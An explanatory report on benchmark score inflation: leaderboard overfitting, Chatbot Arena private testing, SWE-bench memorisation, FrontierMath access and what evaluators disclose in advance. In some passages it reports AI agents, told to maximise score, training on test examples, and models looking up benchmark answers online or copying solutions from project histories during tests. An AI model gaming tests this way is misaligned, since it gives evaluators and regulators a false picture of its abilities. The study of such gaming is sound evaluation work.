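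Under Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt's *Ladder*, also from 2015, a leaderboard publishes a new, rounded score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set amount. This mostly defeats the majority-vote trick, because even without a minimum step only about five in 100 random submissions would set a new record, and the developer learns almost nothing about the other 95.

Bertran and colleagues tested a stricter version that returns only "improved" or "not improved" and stops after seven improvements. Over 50 tries, this allows at most about 14 million sequences of answers up to the seventh improvement, compared with 2^50, or about a million billion, without that limit. With 5,000 test items, the guaranteed margin is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 points for the seventh. For a 500-item safety test, the same calculation gives a margin of about 15 points at the seventh improvement,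 which is too wide to support a pass mark of 2% failures.

The Ladder also assumes that the leaderboard has a single notion of "best". *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that its protection weakens as the number of criteria grows. With several criteria, a submission can be the best under one weighting but not another, which means that many more submissions reveal information about the test set. For a fixed number of criteria, the test size needed grows like log k. Once the number of criteria reaches the order of log k, the test size needed grows like √k, as fast as when the evaluator has to give an accurate score for every adaptive submission.

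Allouah and Duchi demonstrated the problem by attacking snapshots of four language-model benchmarks, each with five to ten criteria. Each submission was a router that sent prompts at random to one of two existing models, and the final submission was a majority vote of the routers. The attacker learned either only new record totals or the task-by-task scores of every router that no earlier submission had beaten on every task. With totals, the attacker took a first place that disappeared on held-out items in 49% of trials. With task scores, the rate was 95%. On HELM Lite, it rose from under 1% to 99%. The attack used thousands of submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. Still, evaluators of safety tests often report failures by category, such as weapons, fraud and self-harm, and it would be a mistake to assume that this feedback is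 as safe as a single total.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined private testing on Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. They combined records of about 2 million battles (the site's term for head-to-head votes) covering 243 models from 42 providers. Public data left out private tests, so they also collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025, in which they asked each anonymous model who had made it.

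*The Leaderboard Illusion* attributes 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. It attributes another 16 on the leaderboard for image tasks to Meta. These attributions rely on how the models identified themselves, which models sometimes get wrong. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. A later abstract of the paper, for the NeurIPS conference, describes one provider that tested 27 variants before releasing a model that placed second.

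A score on Arena depends on how often a model wins and against whom. A model that leads another by 50 points wins about 57% of their battles, ignoring ties. In Singh and colleagues' main simulation, testing 20 variants and publishing the best raised the expected score by about 50 points. A summary box in the paper gives 100 points for 10 variants, which doesn't match the main text or the appendix.

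They also ran a live experiment, submitting the same Cohere model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Each score was uncertain by roughly 20 to 30 points either way, so chance could easily explain the first gap, but the second probably includes some real difference.

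LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* also makes the point about chance but disputes the simulation. LMArena's own simulation found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the larger figure does not separate luck from real differences between variants, and that finding the best variant is part of what a benchmark is for.

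Singh and colleagues' estimate of how far luck alone can lift a score is close to LMArena's once it is corrected. By their formula, a score has a standard error of about 6.3 points after 3,000 votes, and they calculate that the best of 50 identical variants gains 17.7 points. They treat σ√(2 ln N) as the exact average gain, but it is an upper limit. The true average for independent errors is about 14 points, not far from LMArena's 11. The larger estimates come from assuming that the variants differ. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of 50 will lead the typical variant by about 47 points. Using the fraction given earlier, about 43 of those points are real, in that Arena's voters do prefer that variant, and about 4 are luck.

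LMArena is therefore right that most of such a gain would remain after more voting. Singh and colleagues' complaint about fairness is also valid, because a laboratory that submits only one candidate gets none of the gain, and a weaker family of models can outrank a stronger one. Someone choosing between two released models can mostly ignore this problem, but it matters to anyone using the ranking to judge which laboratory generally builds better models.

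The two sides also disagree about access. Singh and colleagues describe an unstated policy that favoured a few providers. LMArena replies that it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It also promised to state explicitly in a future policy that everyone may test several variants, which suggests the existing wording hadn't made this clear.

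### Training on Arena's prompts

Private testing also gives a developer users' prompts, which it can train on. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. They attributed the imbalance to private variants, how often Arena showed each model, and Arena's retirement of older models. They counted 205 models that Arena had effectively stopped showing, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

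To measure the effect of such data, they fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model in the same way, except that Arena data made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training mix. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. As the share of Arena data rose, the win rate went from 23.5% to 42.7% to 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, in the same order.

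LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much in live voting. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings had a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. That correlation comes from models that weren't trained for this experiment, and it may be weaker for models tuned to Arena-style prompts. The MMLU scores show that the gain didn't extend to general knowledge, but a model can get better at conversation without knowing more. The experiment is good evidence that practice on similar prompts can more than double a score on one test, but it doesn't show how much the improvement would please users elsewhere. According to the news site The Decoder, LMArena considers it a good thing to optimise models for the preferences of millions of people.

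Although Arena's users write their own prompts, many are not new. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts their models received in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. Removing duplicates and near duplicates from the prompts they received over several months cut the total by about a fifth on average.

### Arena's new rules and the Llama 4 Maverick episode

In its reply, LMArena announced a rule for heavy pre-release testing, which it later included in its *Leaderboard Policy*. If a provider tests more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena marks the score "provisional" until the released model has collected 2,000 fresh votes. The score would be free of selection luck if LMArena calculated it from the new votes alone. If LMArena added them to 3,000 old votes, for example, about three-fifths of the excess from selection luck would remain, because the old votes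 would make up three-fifths of the total.

Singh and colleagues had asked for further changes, including publishing every tested variant's score. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* had let providers withdraw an unreleased model and privately receive its result and up to 20% of the votes. Arena still lets some providers test more variants than others and adds only the released model's score to the public leaderboard.

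Voters may also have tested a different model from the one the public received. Meta's launch announcement for Llama 4 Maverick advertised a score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version". In April 2025, after the release, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the version on the leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted both statements. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the battles. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the customized model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The standard version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

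More votes would not have corrected this error. The score of 1,417 may have been accurate for the experimental model, but most readers would have taken it as a result for the model they could download. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If a company picks the best version separately for each test, it may have no single model that can match all the published scores.

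Arena's April 2026 policy addresses the substitution by requiring a provider to confirm in writing that the model tested before release is identical to the one it intends to release, and to make that model public within two weeks of the score. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can re-evaluate it. An auditor who tests a model before release could adopt the same rule, which would protect against substitution even if the developer had tried only one version.

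### How much overfitting researchers find in practice

Two studies from 2019 found that popular benchmarks mostly hadn't worn out as quickly as the theory predicts, although researchers had reused some of them for years. Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14% on ImageNet, according to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026). But the models ranked in roughly the same order, and Recht's team attributed most of the fall to small differences between the old and new images. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues studied more than 100 machine-learning competitions on the website Kaggle, where entrants see a public ranking during the contest and the organisers use separate data for the final one.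 They found little sign of serious overfitting to the public ranking.

These results are more reassuring about rankings than about pass marks, because a regulator that requires 90% accuracy would care about an 11-point fall whatever caused it.

Bertran and colleagues review several explanations for the lack of overfitting. One is that competing models make similar predictions, which has the same effect as the correlation in the example of 27 versions. Another, which they tested, is that successful methods can be described in a few words, leaving little room for details about particular test items. They had AI agents built on Claude Opus develop models for eight tasks, with up to several hundred rounds of score feedback. Performance on hidden data closely followed performance on the reused test set throughout. Agents that received only the one-bit answers did at least as well on the hidden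 data as those that saw full scores.

Fregonara and colleagues measured selection more directly. They trained 36,000 models on two image-type benchmarks and three language ones. In each run they tried 30 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and compared the winner on a separate validation set with the winner on the test set. Choosing on the test set gave a statistically significant advantage on every benchmark. The advantage was usually small relative to other sources of noise, and both methods often picked the same model. When they tuned every model on the test set, the rankings barely changed. That fits the earlier formula, since a bad learning rate can lower a score by more than luck with the questions changes it. However, they drew the 30 combinations at random instead of using each score to choose the next combination, so their experiment measures selection without adaptation.

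Developers who can train on what they see are a greater concern. To check their method, Fregonara and colleagues trained models directly on the test data. The models scored 100% on both image benchmarks and between 98.9% and 100% on the language ones. Bertran and colleagues also gave their agents the test examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs. For some tasks, they made cheating even easier by using smaller test sets or deliberately wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the result was more than 10% better on the reused test set than on hidden data, often because the agent had added test examples to its training data. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of seeing the examples from that of the aggressive instructions, but it shows that the same kind of agent that hardly overfitted when it saw only scores could overfit heavily under these conditions.

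They then gave a fresh agent a short description of each method and asked it to rebuild the model without access to the test examples. The rebuilt models failed to match the reported scores at each of the 38 overfitted checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64. An auditor could use the same check on a small model or a filter, but retraining a frontier model would usually cost too much.

A developer that received only a few total scores probably gained little beyond the chance boost from picking its highest-scoring version. A reader can estimate that boost from the number of versions and items. Once the developer has the test items, the number of runs no longer limits the inflation, because a model that has memorised all 500 answers can score 100% on its first official attempt.

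## Comparing results on seen and unseen test items

To find out how much exposure raised a score, an evaluator can test the same model on items that its developer could not have seen. If the two sets are equally hard, a model with real ability should do about as well on both. In practice they are rarely exactly equal, so the comparison has three parts:

score on seen items − score on unseen items = score inflation + difference in difficulty + noise

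Seen and unseen items can differ in difficulty, in which case even an unprepared model would score differently on the two sets. An evaluator can estimate this gap by testing a reference model that had no contact with either set.

Suppose Tamarisk's auditor writes 500 new harmful prompts after the October test. The auditor runs them on the October chatbot and on a version from April, when Tamarisk had not yet seen or bought any prompts.

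| Failure rate | Old 500 prompts | New 500 prompts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October version | 3% | 8% | 5 points |
| April version | 11% | 13% | 2 points |

The April version also does slightly worse on the new prompts, which suggests they are about two points harder. That leaves about three points of inflation. The subtraction assumes that the extra difficulty affects both versions about equally. That assumption fails if the reference model is so weak or so strong that it gets nearly the same score on any set.

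### A school district that changed its test

The method comes from American schools. In the 1980s many states and districts began to hold schools accountable for test scores. Scores rose, but people disagreed about whether pupils had learned more. Koretz, Linn and colleagues studied this question in a large, poor urban district that had changed its test (*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, 1991). Education Week's *Question & Answer* (1991) called the work one of the first studies of its kind.

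The district used one commercial multiple-choice test until spring 1986 and switched to a similar one in 1987. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 third-grade pupils in 36 schools. They reported scores as grade equivalents, where 0.1 was one academic month and 3.7 was the national median for that point in the school year.

| Year | Test | Median school's score in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
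| 1986 | Old test, last official year | 4.25 |
| 1987 | New test, first year | 3.7 |
| 1990 | New test, fourth year | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Old test, given by the researchers | 3.83 |

Schools had regained everything they lost in the switch on the official test, but their scores on the old test had fallen by about four months. The new test's publisher had also set its national averages more recently, against stronger pupils. After Koretz and colleagues adjusted for this, the 1990 score on the old test fell to 3.7, six months below the official result. The 1986 score was probably inflated too, since teachers were preparing pupils for that test then.

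Lack of effort on a test that didn't count was not the main explanation for the pupils' lower scores. The researchers checked this by giving another group a *parallel form* of the official test, with different questions built to the same plan, and those scores came within one academic month of the official ones. A change in the pupils' backgrounds was not the main explanation either, because the schools' average minority enrolment had hardly changed.

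The parallel form also shows how an evaluator can miss score inflation. Pupils did about as well on its new questions as on the official test, and did worse only when the test itself changed. Teachers had apparently prepared them more for the kinds of question on the official test than for particular questions. Similarly, an AI evaluator who writes new items of the same kinds as the old ones could get a reassuring result from a model whose developer had tuned it to those kinds of question.

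Koretz and colleagues therefore also wrote a test of the same content in other formats, including open-ended questions. These formats were likely to be harder for anyone, so the researchers first calibrated the test in two other districts that did not prepare pupils for the official one. This calibration serves the same purpose as the April version does for Tamarisk. Even after the correction for difficulty, pupils scored seven academic months lower in mathematics than on the official test, and three months lower in reading.

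The reading results were less consistent. In 1990 the median school did about as well in reading on the old test as on the official one. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this line of research, notes that neither the district nor its tests have ever been named. The researchers had promised confidentiality to get anyone to take part, and one of their main sites still withdrew a few weeks before testing because of the political risk. AI developers with good scores have a similar reason to avoid a second test.

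### Fresh problems for an old arithmetic benchmark

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) reports a comparable experiment on language models. GSM8k is a public set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems from 2021. The researchers had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from a language model.

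The team put most of its work into making the two sets equally hard, matching the number of steps in each solution and the size of the answers. Annotators asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Other annotators solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones in 15 minutes. Two models trained on data from before GSM8k existed did about equally well on both sets, but models that old solve too few problems to be a strong reference.

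Some models, notably in the Phi and Mistral families, scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. The best models of the time showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a capable enough model learns to solve such problems in general, even if its training data include some of the test. Mistral's largest model supports this, because it was the only one in its family without a gap and the company is unlikely to have removed test problems from that model's training data alone. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them.

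These results are dated because school arithmetic no longer challenges leading models, but the team's attempt to explain the gaps is still useful. Training on a text usually makes a model more likely to produce it, so the team calculated how probable the exact GSM8k test problems were under each model. Models that gave the problems a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd, a model trained with feedback on the steps of its solutions, had one of the largest gaps and a fairly low probability. The Llemma models had high probabilities and hardly any gap. Their developers had found a few GSM8k examples in the training data, but this contamination did not inflate the models' scores.

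### What three models remembered of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, the programming test mentioned earlier, consists of 500 real bugs and feature requests from public Python projects. For each one, a model receives the project's code and a description of the problem, and tests then check the model's change. The projects' programmers solved them all years ago, and their solutions, known as *gold patches*, are on the internet.

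OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit from February of that year, in which GPT-5 questioned three models not built for extended reasoning: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 received each task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests. It had 15 turns to get the model being questioned to reveal details that the model could only know from training, and could change its approach after each answer. A second model graded how much was revealed, and another checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not given the answer away.

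Given a fragment of one task description, GPT-5.2 produced the exact gold patch, including a check for a missing password, although the fragment mentioned only a missing username. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method changed in another fix, reproduced the four changed lines and quoted a code comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, reproduced details of the description and the patch, including the line numbers.

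A capable programmer might guess a short fix without having seen it, so a few examples of matching fixes could overstate how much a model remembers. Liang and colleagues addressed this in 2025 by comparing SWE-bench with similar code outside the benchmark. Models reproduced the benchmark's patches far more often, according to *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI concludes that all the frontier models it tested had seen at least some of the problems and solutions. It does not state how many of the 500 tasks each model could reproduce, or how many points this added to the scores.

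The audit also found faulty tests. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that the task description did not mention. In another 18.8%, they checked for functions that the description did not ask for. Because OpenAI selected these tasks for their difficulty, the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed tasks number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark's 500.

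The two problems make each other worse. One task's tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description. A model that solves the problem but gives the function another name fails, while one that remembers the original code passes. If a model solved every sound task and none of the 82 flawed ones, it would score about 84%. The best published score had reached 80.9%, which left little room for improvement without memory or luck. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those tasks add 6.2 percentage points to its score, although nobody has shown that it solved all of them from memory.

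### Why a lower score on SWE-bench Pro is hard to interpret

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a set of 1,865 tasks from the data company Scale AI. When it appeared in September 2025, Scale AI reported that most top models scored over 70% on Verified but that the best reached only about 23% on Pro. Pro's tasks generally require larger changes, so the gap of nearly 50 points should not be read as contamination. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) excluded small fixes, and its reference solutions average 107 lines across four files. On Verified, 161 of the 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines.

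The benchmark's own subsets allow a closer comparison:

- The public set has 731 tasks from 11 open projects.
- The held-out set has 858 similar tasks from 12 other projects. Scale AI keeps them private.
- The commercial set has 276 tasks from the private code of 18 startups. Scale AI publishes scores but no tasks.

In Scale AI's tests, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public set and 17.8% on the commercial set, while GPT-5 scored 23.1% and 14.9%. Chance could explain the first gap, which has a margin of error of about 5.4 points, but probably not the second. Scale AI attributes the lower commercial scores to harder tasks, which is plausible because a startup's private code may be less tidy than a popular open project's. No model could yet have trained on the public set as a benchmark, although the underlying code was already online.

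Later results offer a rough way to separate the two explanations. If developers had since tuned their models to the public tasks, the gap should have grown. In late 2026, Morph, a vendor of AI coding tools, listed Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at 61.5% on the public set and 51.5% on the commercial one. Because these scores are much higher than those from 2025, it makes more sense to compare odds than the gap in percentage points, which looks wider. In 2025, the odds of solving a public task were 1.4 times the odds of solving a commercial task for Claude Opus 4.1, and 1.7 times for GPT-5. For Muse Spark 1.1, they were 1.5 times. This one model shows no sign that inflation has increased.

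Comparing scores on seen and unseen items requires the same test conditions for both. Deng and colleagues list GPT-5 at 41.8% on the public set and 15.7% on the commercial one, but these scores probably come from runs with different settings, because the public score is nearly double the earlier one for the same model and tasks. The paper describes a limit of 50 turns per task, whereas Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard allows 250 turns with no cost limit.

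The held-out set would be the best comparison because it resembles the public one, but Deng and colleagues kept it for future checks on overfitting and gave no results for it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that scores on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken, and retracts the earlier recommendation. If 30% are broken, a model that solved every sound task would score 70%, so at least ten of the 80 points would have come from broken tasks. Some of these tasks have tests so lenient that an incomplete fix passes, so the points need not indicate contamination. OpenAI's February memory probe found fewer and milder cases on Pro, and no model could recite a complete gold patch.

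### FrontierMath, a benchmark that one developer paid for

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems written by experts for Epoch AI. Unusually, one developer, OpenAI, had most of the problems and solutions, while its rivals had none. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the terms. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and may see every problem statement and all the solutions except those for a 50-problem holdout. Epoch AI can test any model and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

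Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. It announced the benchmark in November 2024 but received permission only shortly before OpenAI launched o3. The Decoder reported that OpenAI advertised a score of 25.2% for that model, against a previous best of 2.0%. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI later apologised and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. This promise does not appear in Epoch AI's published terms. As Besiroglu described it, the promise covers training but not using the problems to compare versions of a model during development.

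By the time of GPT-5.4, the private part of FrontierMath consisted of 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 48 harder ones in Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* states that OpenAI had the statements of all 290 lower-tier problems but solutions to only 237. In Tier 4, OpenAI had both the statements and solutions for 28 problems and neither for the other 20. "Held-out" therefore means something weaker in Tiers 1–3 than in Tier 4, because a developer that has a problem's statement can pay a mathematician to solve it.

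| Model and tier | Non-held-out problems solved | Held-out problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |

The gap in Tiers 1–3 is in the direction that inflation would produce, but the Tier 4 gaps are in the opposite direction. Epoch AI found that neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps was statistically significant. Its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* described GPT-5.2 Pro's result as "no evidence of over-fitting".

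That is literally true, but the result also casts doubt on the comparison. If the two Tier 4 sets were equally hard and exposure had no effect, a gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's would arise only about 3% of the time. Seeing a problem is unlikely to make a model worse at it, so the held-out problems are probably easier. Results from an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, fit this pattern. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, five of the eight problems it solved over two runs were among the 20 held out. The three results are not independent, since related models attempted the same problems, but none of them suggests the two sets are equally hard.

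If the held-out problems are easier, they could hide inflation. Suppose an unprepared model would score 40 points higher on them than on the problems OpenAI had seen. GPT-5.2 Pro's 32-point advantage on the held-out problems would then imply eight points of inflation on the seen ones. Models from Google or Anthropic would provide a good baseline, because those companies had no access to the solutions. However, Epoch AI's posts on these runs report separate scores for the two sets only for OpenAI's models.

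Later scores are so close to 100% that comparing seen and unseen problems can show little. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives 98% on Tier 4, and Fortune (2026) gives 97.6%, which matches 40 correct answers out of 41. According to the aggregator LLM Reference, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100% when Epoch AI ran the private Tier 4 set in September 2026. Both models were scored on the version that Epoch AI released in June after correcting errors in 42% of the problems, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier splits.

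Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page doesn't separate results on problems OpenAI had access to from results on held-out problems. GPT-6.1 Sol's perfect score makes that breakdown unnecessary, because the model must have solved the held-out problems too. Its total therefore can't depend on answers that OpenAI had received from Epoch AI, whereas a mid-range score could. It is unclear whether the held-out problems were still unseen, since Epoch AI had already sent them to several OpenAI models.

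### How large a gap the comparison can find

A comparison that finds no significant gap is reassuring only if it could have found one. For two sets with n₁ and n₂ items, and a model that solves a share p of both, the standard error of the gap is

√(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

With 237 and 53 problems and a score near 50%, this is 7.6 percentage points. By the usual convention, a gap is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or about 15 points. Even if the true gap were exactly 15 points, noise would push the observed gap below the threshold half the time. For the comparison to succeed 80% of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

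(1.96 + 0.84) × 7.6 ≈ 21 points

If OpenAI's access had inflated the score by ten points, this test would have detected it only about a quarter of the time. The gap of about ten points that Epoch AI observed is compatible with anything from a score five points higher on the held-out problems to one 25 points higher on the others. Readers would learn much more from that range than from the phrase "not statistically significant".

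| Comparison | Seen items | Unseen items | Gap found 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | 28 | 20 | 41 points |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | 237 | 53 | 21 points |
| SWE-bench Pro, public and commercial | 731 | 276 | 10 points |
| Two sets of 500 | 500 | 500 | 9 points |
| SWE-bench Pro, public and held-out | 731 | 858 | 7 points |

These figures assume scores near 50% and independent items. Tasks from the same software project tend to resemble each other, so the true figures for SWE-bench Pro are somewhat larger.

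Enlarging only one set has limited value. With 237 seen problems, the smallest detectable gap would still be about nine points even with an unlimited supply of unseen ones. Detecting a five-point gap would take nearly 1,600 items in each set. Running the model more often on the same items does not help much either. When Vrdoljak and colleagues ran seven models five times each on 100 programming tasks, the uncertainty from the choice of tasks was two to ten times as large as that from rerunning the models. They have published 24 of the tasks and kept 76 private. Judging by how much the two best models' scores vary between tasks, a later comparison of the public and private tasks could reliably detect only gaps of at least about 16 to 18 points.

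Safety tests with low failure rates are easier to check, because scores near 0% or 100% vary less by chance. If a model fails 3% of 500 seen prompts, 500 fresh prompts will usually be enough to detect a true failure rate of 7% or more. Correcting for difficulty adds back some of this variation. Tamarisk's estimate of three points of inflation depends on four failure rates, each with its own error, and has a margin of error of roughly five points either way. The auditor could report no sign of large inflation, but could not rule out inflation of a few points.

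### What the other checks miss

Evaluators often lack a second set of items and look for traces of the first one instead. The available checks mostly detect copying.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting items with new wording or numbers | Dependence on the original text | A learned method that works only on that type of item |
| Searching for canary strings | Copies of the test that still contain the string | Copies without it, including the original sources of the items |
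| Probing the model's memory | Answers that the model can recite | Knowledge that it can use but not recite |
| Searching training data for similar text | Copies and close paraphrases | Data the evaluator cannot search, and similar tasks with different text |

Rewriting a test item takes little work, and the new version is about as hard as the original. Some researchers therefore write problems as small programs that generate fresh numbers for every test. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, such variants cover only a tiny fraction of possible problems. A model that has learned a template for questions about trains will answer them correctly whatever the speeds and distances.

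Canary strings depend on other people's cooperation. OpenAI advises developers to filter out any training document that contains one, but anyone who reposts a test item can omit the string. The answers in SWE-bench come from the projects' own code, which never had a canary string.

As Math-Shepherd illustrated, a model can have an inflated score without reciting the test, so memory probes can miss the inflation. They also miss answers that a model finds during the test. NIST describes how Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. Scores fell by about 15% once Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. Existing papers can help a model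 solve even a held-out item. On one Tier 4 problem in FrontierMath, GPT-5.4 Pro appears to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work.

The biggest problem this comparison can miss is practice on similar tasks, like the 3,000 that Tamarisk bought, which need not copy any test items. The software around a model can also be fitted to a test. *SWE-rebench* (2025) notes that developers often tune their agents' prompts and tools on parts of SWE-bench, which can fit them to its peculiarities without any training on the answers. New items made the same way may not expose this, just as the parallel form did not in 1990.

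When different authors test the same ability in a different format, the results are more likely to reveal tuning to a benchmark's style, but they are also harder to interpret. On the programming benchmark DeepSWE, four leading models all score between 71.4% and 72.3%. On the new tasks that Vrdoljak and colleagues commissioned, the same models' scores are far apart: Claude Opus 5.5 scores 67.3%, GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 40.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 32.5%. Tuning to DeepSWE's style could produce this pattern, but so could the new benchmark's partial credit, different tools or harder tasks. Vrdoljak and colleagues call the comparison only indicative.

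Koretz's team could calibrate their alternative test in districts that did not prepare pupils for the official one. To do the same, an AI evaluator needs models whose developers did not train for the benchmark's style, and these are hard to find for a popular benchmark. Older versions of the same model may be the best substitute, if the developer has kept them and a prior-access record shows what access preceded each one.

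## Deciding what to tell the developer in advance

To detect whether a preview has inflated a score, an evaluator needs fresh items, a reference model and often more test questions than it has. It can avoid much of this work by deciding beforehand what the developer may know. Complete secrecy is rarely the best choice, because some information helps the developer build a better system and barely changes what the system's score means.

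The table covers seven things an evaluator could disclose before a test on which a regulator or insurer will rely.

| Information | What disclosure buys | What it costs | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property tested | Time to build for it, and outside debate about whether it is the right one | Neglect of anything off the list | Publish |
| Pass mark | Planning, and a chance to contest an arbitrary line | Work may stop at the line, and near misses invite another try | Publish, and limit attempts |
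| Format | Fewer failures from technical mismatches | Practice at the format instead of the skill | Publish technical requirements, vary the style of the items |
| Sample items | A shared reading of vague terms | A template for thousands of look-alikes | Publish a few, written for the purpose |
| Grader | Outsiders can find its errors | Answers fitted to its quirks | Publish the marking guide, keep the software private |
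| Live items | Experts can find faulty ones | The score no longer predicts results on new items | Show them only after the official run |
| Date | Staff and a stable version are ready | Temporary good behaviour | Announce it, unless the test covers how staff respond |

If a developer knows only that the auditor will test requests for help with fraud, it can do little to prepare except improve how its model handles fraud. Revealing the pass mark is slightly riskier. If the limit is 2% and a model fails 2.1% of the time, the developer has a reason to submit another version and hope for better luck, but the evaluator can prevent this by limiting attempts.

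The developer needs to know whether the model will have a web browser and how much time it will have, but not that every harmful request will arrive in a single message framed as fiction. Sample items help show what "serious harm" means, but ISED warns that developers can use released items to generate synthetic training data. It concludes that evaluators must withhold a large proportion of a test to reduce contamination substantially.

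A developer that sees the marking guide learns what counts as a refusal. With the grading software, it could score its own answers as often as it liked, which amounts to an unlimited preview. Knowing the audit date matters little if the developer has already frozen the model. It matters more if staff can behave differently for a week. Vehicle regulators make some emissions checks unannounced for a similar reason.

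### The case for rehearsal

The main purpose of testing a system before release is to find faults while the developer can still fix them. On the auditor's new prompts, Tamarisk's failure rate fell from 13% in April to 8% in October, or 50,000 fewer harmful answers per million such requests. The official figure of 3% was too low, which is a problem for the insurer, but the preparation still made the chatbot safer. An auditor who never reveals a failing prompt protects the test but leaves people exposed to the fault, and some of the harm may be irreversible. The auditor can replace revealed prompts by writing another 500.

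Secret criteria are also hard to contest. A developer that fails a secret test can't show that a question was faulty or that the grader misread an answer, and outsiders can't argue that the test measures the wrong thing. Engineers could find the flaws in SWE-bench Verified because they could read its tests. If the tests had been secret, models would have kept losing marks for failing to guess a function's name, and nobody outside could have explained why.

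A model can fail a test for technical reasons unrelated to its abilities. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists several causes, including a wrongly configured prompt template and a compressed copy of the model that performs worse than the original. These faults can be hard to see in a total score. The guide advises evaluators to run a few exploratory items and compare the results with the developer's own. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators with time to rerun and debug a test are less likely to miss a dangerous ability or to overstate one. Yet the UK institute and the evaluator Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

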